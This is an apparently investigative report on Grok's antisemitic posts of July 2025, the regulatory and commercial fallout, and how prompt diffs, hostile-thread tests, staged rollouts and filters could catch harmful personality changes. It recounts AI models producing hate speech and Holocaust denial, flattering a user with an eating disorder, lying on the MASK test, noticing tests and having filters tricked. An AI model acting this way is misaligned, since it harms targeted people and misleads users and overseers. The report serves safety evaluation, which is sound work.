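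Two days later, xAI blamed an accident involving other instructions. If the company was right, Gawkowski's argument is weak for the posts of 8 July but stronger for the previous weekend's replies alleging Jewish control of the media, which came before the faulty update.

Gawkowski also warned that Poland could ban X, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*. Poland did not do so, and he was still posting on X in January 2026. That month, President Karol Nawrocki vetoed a bill that would have implemented the Digital Services Act in Poland and let state authorities order the removal of illegal content. He objected that it would introduce "administrative censorship", as PAP's *Global big techs not exempt from EU digital laws, says Polish minister* reports.

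### Does the Commission's case cover hate speech?

The Commission, the EU's executive, first said it was taking Poland's complaint "very seriously" but gave no details. On 19 September 2025, it sent X a formal request for information about Grok. According to the Commission's later press release, reprinted by the technology site IT-Online, the request included questions about the antisemitic content of mid-2025. This is the clearest evidence that the July posts led the Commission to act.

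In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for reasons unrelated to Grok: its misleading blue checkmarks, its poor public archive of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers access to public data.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026, a few weeks after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. In its summary, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission says it will examine risks "related to the dissemination of illegal content", and gives manipulated sexual images as the example. The summary also lists gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being, but doesn't mention hate speech or antisemitism.

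The investigation can probably still cover hate speech, because "illegal content" is a broad category and the Commission introduces the images with the word "including". The Commission also extended an older case against X, opened in December 2023, which already dealt with illegal content more generally. The extension covers a new system that uses Grok to choose which posts people see. Even so, the image scandal clearly prompted the 2026 investigation, and the full press release mentions the antisemitic posts only as background. The Commission could rule against X on the images alone, without reaching a view on what happened in July 2025.

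Gawkowski said that the Commission had opened the case at Poland's request. Poland's letter may well have led to the September questions, but it is a less convincing explanation for the January investigation, since Gawkowski himself defended that decision by citing sexualised images. French ministers had also asked regulators to look at those images earlier that month.

The case was still undecided in early December 2026. By then, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission had fined only three companies under the Act: X, for the older faults, and the Chinese online shops Temu and AliExpress. Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to hold up in court and that it would rather get platforms to improve than punish them for the sake of punishment.

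### Would a change of persona need a risk assessment?

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. X must assess the systemic risks of its service and related systems, such as the spread of illegal content and threats to fundamental rights. It must do this every year and before it deploys a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, X must then take reasonable and effective measures to reduce them, and fines can reach 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

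There appears to be no ruling on whether a new personality counts as a functionality. X could argue that the word means something users can do, such as tagging the bot under a post or asking it to edit a photo. Rewriting a system prompt doesn't add anything like that. xAI also changed Grok's prompts several times in one week in July 2025, and it would be unreasonable to expect a report to the European Commission before each edit.

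The counterargument is that the Act is about changes in risk, and one sentence in a system prompt affects every reply the bot posts in public. The phrase "critical impact" is a reasonable place to draw the line. An instruction on how to format a table wouldn't qualify, but one on how to handle politically incorrect claims on a network used by tens of millions of Europeans plausibly would, especially as the bot had cast doubt on the Holocaust seven weeks earlier.

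Even this broad reading would only have required an assessment of the lines that xAI deliberately published on 6 July. By xAI's account, the retired instructions were added by accident the next night, and a company can't assess a change that it doesn't know it is making. The duty to reduce risks is more useful here because it doesn't depend on intent, so Gawkowski did not need to show that xAI had designed the harm. X could have broken the rules by letting a chatbot with that history post in public without an adequate check on its replies.

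X does not seem to have asked these questions. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a risk. She examined the corporate and technical links between the two services and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. Her article is an opinion piece based on a study she has not yet published, but the omission is hard to defend for the @grok bot, which exists to post on X.

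Vergnolle thinks the images should be an easy case, because nobody seriously disputes that sexual images of children are illegal. Much of what Grok wrote in July is a harder case, because EU countries define illegal hate speech differently, and a sneer about a surname may be vile but legal in some of them.

### France and the Auschwitz post

The French inquiry concerns a French post from November 2025 in which Grok repeated Holocaust denial about Auschwitz, though the inquiry is often mentioned alongside the "MechaHitler" affair. France has outlawed denial of the Nazis' crimes against humanity since 1990, so its prosecutors had a much firmer legal basis than Poland did.

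The investigation of X that now includes the post began with allegations that the company had abused its algorithms and extracted data fraudulently, and later grew to include Grok's sexual deepfakes. On 3 February 2026, French police and the EU police agency Europol searched X's Paris offices. The prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, and when he didn't appear, they said his absence would not stop the investigation.

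### Washington's complaints and contracts

On 8 July, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) condemned Grok's posts as "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Reuters reported that Grok's account began removing posts after complaints from the ADL and X users. Within days, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Tom Suozzi, both Democrats, and Don Bacon, a Republican, wrote to Musk about the posts, though such letters don't oblige a company to act.

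On 14 July the Pentagon announced an agreement under which xAI could earn up to $200 million, the same ceiling as in the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The award shows that officials saw no reason to delay, but not that they approved of the bot's behaviour, since the department had presumably chosen the companies before Grok's posts. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to question the decision.

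The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, had been preparing to offer Grok to the rest of the government, but Wired reported in August 2025 that the agency dropped xAI after the antisemitic posts. It went ahead with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Later that month, Wired published details of an internal email instructing GSA staff, at the White House's direction, to put Grok back on their list.

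The GSA announced a deal with xAI on 25 September. Agencies can use Grok for unclassified work until March 2027 for 42 cents, presumably a joke about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which 42 is the answer to everything. The other companies had offered their chatbots for a dollar or less, so the aim was to win users, not revenue.

By 2026 the Pentagon was using Grok. Its AI chief said Grok was part of Project Maven, a system the military used in strikes during that year's war with Iran, and was one of four AI systems supporting critical operations on classified networks. In late summer the department also made a version of Grok available to staff on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform.

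### Linda Yaccarino's resignation

Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, announced on 9 July, the morning after the posts, that she was leaving. She gave no reason and didn't mention Grok. The New York Times reported that she had discussed her plans with colleagues before the incident. There is no public evidence that the posts caused her departure, though many people connected the two because of the timing. The Paris prosecutors summoned her to the April hearing too. She had left four months before the Auschwitz post, so they presumably wanted to ask about the older allegations.

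### What the episode cost xAI

xAI's most concrete loss was the GSA deal, which it appears to have won back in about 11 weeks. Because the deal was priced at 42 cents, the delay cost xAI almost nothing in sales, but it gave rivals a head start in getting civil servants used to their products. The public bot also stopped posting for a few days.

Ordinary users do not seem to have left in large numbers. PPC Land puts Grok's share of the chatbot market at 2.6% in June 2025, 2.4% in October and 3.5% in January 2026. It also reports a 17% rise in users after the launch of Grok 4, which came the day after the posts. Because the two events were so close, the effect of the posts cannot be isolated, and some people who would otherwise have tried the new model may have stayed away. But if the posts drove users off, the loss was small enough for the launch to mask.

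Musk also owns or runs some of Grok's most important customers, which limited the damage. Tesla began adding Grok to its cars on 12 July, the day xAI's apology made the news, when an outside carmaker might have waited.

Governments responded more strongly to the image scandal. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked Grok, for between five days and about three weeks, and the Commission opened its formal investigation within weeks. The antisemitic posts had led only to written questions after ten weeks. Some of the difference is justified, because the images were more clearly illegal and hurt many more identifiable people. Any remaining financial risk to xAI from the July 2025 posts depends largely on whether the Commission includes hate speech in the case it opened over the images.

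## What tests can catch a harmful personality change before release?

About eleven weeks before Grok praised Hitler, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users and agree with nearly anything they said. OpenAI also had to withdraw its change. It later described which tests the update had passed and which warning the company had overruled, so the case shows more clearly than Grok's how a company can test a chatbot and still miss a change in its character.

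### How a flattering ChatGPT passed its tests

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* means that a model "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". It can do harm. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger pangs. It replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

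OpenAI published two posts explaining the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. In the first, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had wanted a more intuitive default personality and had relied too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found that post "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to the report engineers write after a service outage.

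The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried it and seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm done by malicious users, while sycophancy harmed ordinary users asking for advice. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

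The only warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour felt "slightly off", though they were thinking more about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI chose the good numbers over the testers' impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability or hallucination (making things up) as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the measurements look good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned an extra trial phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

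The two failures compare as follows:

| | ChatGPT, April 2025 | The @grok bot, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause, by the company's account | New training, which changed the weights | Retired instructions, which a code change added to the prompt |
| Warning before release | Testers thought it "slightly off" | None that xAI has disclosed |
| Detection | Two days of watching usage and feedback | xAI noticed bad replies the next morning |
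| Time to first remedy | Just over three days after the rollout began | About 16 hours |
| Detailed explanation | Eight days after the rollout began | Four days after the fault |

xAI was faster, but it had an easier repair to make. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to put the old model back, whereas xAI only had to remove some text. OpenAI also reached for the prompt first. Late on the Sunday, it edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and it began restoring the old weights on the Monday.

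xAI released the exact wording it blamed for the posts, while OpenAI described its reward signals only in general terms. But OpenAI explained which of its checks had failed and why, and xAI has never said whether the faulty update went through any checks.

OpenAI's trial with real users measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being flattered. Far-right users were delighted with Grok on 8 July, so if xAI had judged the change by likes or replies, the bot could have passed with a higher score than usual.

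### Checking the text the model actually receives

xAI had promised in May that no employee could change the prompt without review. That safeguard did not stop the eleven retired instructions, which by xAI's account came from a different program and not from the prompt file.

Before any software update goes live, a script can assemble the full prompt for a few sample threads and compare it with the last approved version, ignoring the parts that are supposed to vary, such as the date and the users' posts. If anything else differs, the update waits until a person has read the difference. This comparison would have clearly shown the eleven additional instructions. It takes very little effort, and it is the safeguard most likely to have prevented the worst day of posts.

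The comparison would not have flagged the lines that xAI published on 6 July, including the "politically incorrect" line, because xAI had written and approved them.

The same script could publish the finished prompt each time it changed. xAI had been publishing its prompts since May, but by hand. Automatic publication would have let outsiders read the eleven lines by the morning of 8 July, about four days before xAI disclosed them. It probably would not have stopped the posts, because a reader would have had to notice a line, guess its effect and persuade the company to act. The "politically incorrect" line had already been public for about two days by that morning.

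xAI seems to have kept its manual process after the scandal. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, the company apparently added instructions against misuse to Grok's prompt in late August 2025, and they appeared in the public file only later.

### Testing on hostile threads and neutral questions

xAI says it already tested the whole bot against the kinds of people found on X and had staff try to provoke it. Running these tests on every change to the finished prompt, and not only on new models, would very probably have caught the Hitler posts, because users got them with short, fairly obvious questions.

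A test of this kind needs enough runs, since the bot chooses its words partly by chance. If a fraction *p* of replies is abusive, the probability of seeing at least one in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If Grok made 1,000 abusive posts in the 16 hours, the rate would be 0.25%. At that rate, a tester who ran 100 ordinary threads would have a 22% chance of seeing an abusive reply, and would need about 1,200 threads for a 95% chance. But if 5% of replies are abusive when the thread is already hostile, 60 hostile threads are enough for a 95% chance. The 5% rate is an assumption, but the calculation shows why testers should spend most of their effort on threads where abuse is likely.

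Tests still need neutral questions, because Grok sneered at the surname Steinberg unprompted when someone asked it who a woman was. The question alone would probably not have reproduced that reply, since Grok had apparently found hostile posts by searching X. The test therefore has to supply a thread and search results, including some results from troll accounts.

xAI later published a test that could have measured the political tilt of early July. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), released on 20 August, the company describes asking Grok pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another model then judges whether the two answers differ in forcefulness, hedging or moral language, and scores each pair from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias). Grok 4 averaged 0.36. Political violence was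 also the subject on which the New York Times found Grok's clearest change of position.

Comparing the old prompt with the new one on such pairs would have taken an afternoon. But xAI might not have acted on the result. Musk had complained that Grok was repeating the legacy media, and he may have seen a shift to the right as progress. For such a test to catch a harmful change, somebody has to decide beforehand how much political movement counts as a fault.

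Tests may also miss harmful behavior in languages they don't cover. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company's earlier refusal tests had mistakenly used only English prompts. The corrected tests covered English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, but not Polish or Turkish, two languages in which Grok had abused politicians in July 2025.

### Limiting the damage after release

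Some faults will pass any test, so companies often give a new version to a small share of users first. xAI mentioned no such step in its May promises or in its description of its usual checks. It was evidently able to do this, since it quietly tested Grok 4.1 on live traffic for two weeks in November 2025.

At the same assumed rate, the bot would have written about ten abusive posts instead of 1,000 if only 1% of threads had received the faulty prompt on 8 July. It might have written even fewer, because trolls would have found it harder to reproduce what they had seen in other people's screenshots. Every reply in a thread would have to use the same prompt, because a bot that reads its own earlier posts can carry their tone into a reply written with the good prompt.

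A useful measure for the trial would be the share of replies that a classifier labels as hateful, compared with the share among users who still have the old version. Ten bad posts spread over 16 hours are easy to overlook, and user approval is not enough, because OpenAI's trial users had approved of a harmful model.

The same count could trigger an alarm. xAI had promised something similar in May, when it said a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. in California, but xAI said it noticed the problem the next morning and switched the bot off that afternoon. The company seems to have lacked a rule, agreed in advance, for when to switch it off.

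A monitoring rule might automatically restore the previous software if the share of hateful replies doubled within an hour. This is less drastic than silencing the bot, so staff would have less reason to hesitate. The rule would have shortened the episode but not prevented it, and it would have missed the few replies about Hollywood on 5 and 6 July.

A filter that checks each reply before it is posted could have stopped individual posts, whatever caused them. It is unclear whether xAI had one in early July. If so, the filter failed to block praise of Hitler, which even a simple filter should recognise. The phrase "every damn time" is harder to catch because it is harmless in most sentences.

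xAI's own figures show how filters perform under pressure. Its filter for dangerous biology questions missed 3% of direct requests, but 20% when users added text designed to trick it, as xAI reported for Grok 4.1. The corresponding figures for chemistry were 0% and 12%. Those filters check what users ask, and hate speech is a different problem, but the bot on X attracts a lot of people who enjoy finding ways round a filter.

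### Does a prompt edit trigger testing at xAI?

When the July posts appeared, xAI had only a draft safety policy, published in February with placeholders such as "X%" in place of several limits (xAI, 2025). The draft applied only to future models not yet in development. That excluded Grok 3, which wrote the posts. It also excluded Grok 4, since by xAI's later account its training began around September 2024. The company promised a new version within three months but took six months to publish it.

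Grok 4 came out on 9 July without the usual documentation. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's warnings that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Willison complained that the model lacked even a model card and said xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok. xAI published the card six weeks after the launch.

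xAI's final policy of August 2025 covers two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). It focuses on events that might kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which is far above the harm an abusive chatbot would cause. The policy lists system prompts among the company's safeguards but does not require any test when someone edits one.

Under the policy, xAI would release a model only if it lied on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a test that compares what a model says when it has a reason to lie with what it says it believes when asked separately. The LessWrong critic calls xAI's limits "near-meaningless". Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions and one version of Grok 4.1 on 49%, so the newer model lied more often and still passed.

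xAI also wrote that its models did not show high levels of "concerning propensities" in real-world settings, six weeks after the MechaHitler posts. By propensities it meant mainly deception and sycophancy, so the claim may be narrower than it sounds. Even so, Musk had just described Grok as "too eager to please", which is close to a definition of sycophancy.

The model card for Grok 4 makes the lack of a rule on prompts harder to defend. xAI reported that its "primary safeguard" against deception, bias and manipulation was wording in the system prompt, and that adding this wording sharply reduced deception and political bias. By the company's own evidence, the system prompt is a safety control, and removing or contradicting this wording could make Grok less honest.

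xAI published results for the version sold to businesses and for the web version, but not for the @grok bot. A month later, in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it said that it placed a fixed reminder of its safety policy ahead of the instructions that businesses write. That protects against a customer's bad prompt better than against xAI's own.

In November 2025, xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the system prompt that customers would actually get, which was an improvement. The release was the closest thing xAI has documented to a personality update, since xAI advertised "more natural, fluid dialogue". The sycophancy score rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering and 0.23 for the version that doesn't. The test adds a wrong suggestion to a question, so it measures how far a user can mislead the model. xAI set no limit on this score and released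 the model. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in May, it would have had to consider delaying a release because of such a result.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests in which an automated auditor pressed the model to help with misuse while it carried out tasks. When the system prompt also encouraged misuse, the violation rate was 0.32, compared with 0.16 for Grok 4 and 0.20 for Grok 4.1. xAI attributed the rise to improved obedience to system prompts. Greater obedience makes a model easier for its developer to control, but it probably also increases the damage a mistake in the prompt can do.

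The same card includes a test closer to the July fault. xAI made two copies of real conversations and gave the user opposite beliefs in each pair, for instance that aliens are real in one copy and that they aren't in the other. Grok 4.20's answers differed substantially in 35% of the pairs, compared with 36% for Grok 4. In effect, the test measures whether the chatbot tells people what they want to hear. xAI could run it on hostile threads with very few changes.

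xAI (2025) revised the policy at the end of December 2025 and promised that pre-deployment reviews would include benchmark results and the effectiveness of safeguards. It also listed alerts on public comments from X as a way to discover serious incidents. The newest version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026, names four occasions that may lead to new tests: the release of an updated model, a serious incident, a change in how xAI uses the model that materially increases risk, and a reason to think that earlier conclusions about risk no longer hold.

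The policy's list of occasions for testing does not include prompt edits. An edit like the one of 6 July 2025 might count as a change in use, but someone would first have to decide that it increased the risk, which is what a test is meant to find out. The company also wrote only that it "may" run tests on these occasions. The policy concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so hateful replies would not fit it well.

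Recent model cards leave the public bot in the same position. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes "epistemic bias" among its tests of behaviour. In the contents list of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026), that part names only honesty under pressure and sycophancy. Grok 4.6 went first to programmers and office users, and the company planned to add it to X later. The published results therefore describe the model before it was given the role, and perhaps the instructions, that caused the trouble in 2025.

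In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave xAI a failing grade and ranked it seventh, down from fourth. DeepSeek and Mistral also failed. The index covers much more than personality, so it is only indirect evidence about how xAI handles its prompts.

### What other developers require

xAI's gap is a common one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scores companies' policies against 65 criteria, describes these frameworks as plans for catastrophic risks. A company can follow such a plan faithfully and still release a chatbot that insults people, because nobody wrote the plan with insults in mind.

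OpenAI's rules of May 2025 go further by making personality a reason to block a launch. When the company wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", it was describing updates to its models, which change the weights. It did not promise to test every edit to a system prompt, and it mentioned no tests of the new wording when it described the emergency edit that Sunday night.

Anthropic's proposals for a transparency law would require developers to update their safety disclosures when they have "substantially modified" a model. A lawyer could argue that a new prompt modifies the product and not the model. If that argument held, a company could change a chatbot's whole personality without having to publish anything, as long as it didn't change the weights.

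The expected change in behaviour would be a better trigger for testing. Adding one sentence about political correctness to a bot's instructions calls for much more scrutiny of its politics than retraining the model's weights to write neater tables. Companies could list the subjects that always require a test, such as tone, refusals, political claims, trust in sources and how the bot treats the people it talks about. All three lines that xAI blamed for the July posts would have required a test under such a list.

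### The costs of testing and of caution

Developers have good reasons not to test each prompt edit as thoroughly as a new model. They edit prompts often, and quick edits let them fix harmful behavior sooner. Within days, xAI stopped Grok 4 from giving its surname as "Hitler". If OpenAI had required a week of tests before changing ChatGPT's prompt, people in distress would have spent another week with a chatbot that agreed with them.

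Full testing of a model is also slow and expensive, since it involves outside experts, several languages and staff who spend days trying to break it. A short test of a prompt is much cheaper. Five thousand test replies would be about 0.1% of what the bot probably writes in a week. Most of the work is preparing realistic threads and having people read the doubtful answers, because an automated judge will mistake some jokes for hatred and miss some hatred phrased as a joke.

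Tests should count unnecessary refusals as well as abuse, or engineers will improve the abuse figure by making the bot say less. xAI says it trains Grok to refuse clearly criminal requests without refusing "sensitive or controversial queries", which is a reasonable aim. A bot that won't discuss the Holocaust can't correct someone who denies it. A strict filter on the word "Hitler" would block historians, and a bot that declines every political question is little use as a fact checker.

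Testing before release also has limits that more money can't remove. A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In its audits of Grok 4.20, xAI found that the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9% of cases, a figure that would miss any cases where the model recognised a test but didn't write that down. OpenAI also concluded that real use reveals subtle changes of tone that its tests miss.

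xAI makes a stronger claim. In its August 2025 policy, xAI argued that putting Grok on X, where everyone can see it, speeds up the discovery of risks. There is some truth in this, because outsiders found most of Grok's faults within hours or days. But they found them after Grok had published them, and Will Stancil had not volunteered to be part of a test. OpenAI's planned trial phase would get much of the same information from people who had agreed to take part.

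A sensible compromise is to let an emergency edit go out immediately, with tests to follow, if it deletes a line or restores wording that has already passed. An edit that changes the bot's tone or its treatment of contested claims can wait a few hours for a comparison with the old prompt. Under that rule, the lines xAI added on the evening of Sunday, 6 July would have waited. They weren't urgent, and xAI could have tested them on Monday.
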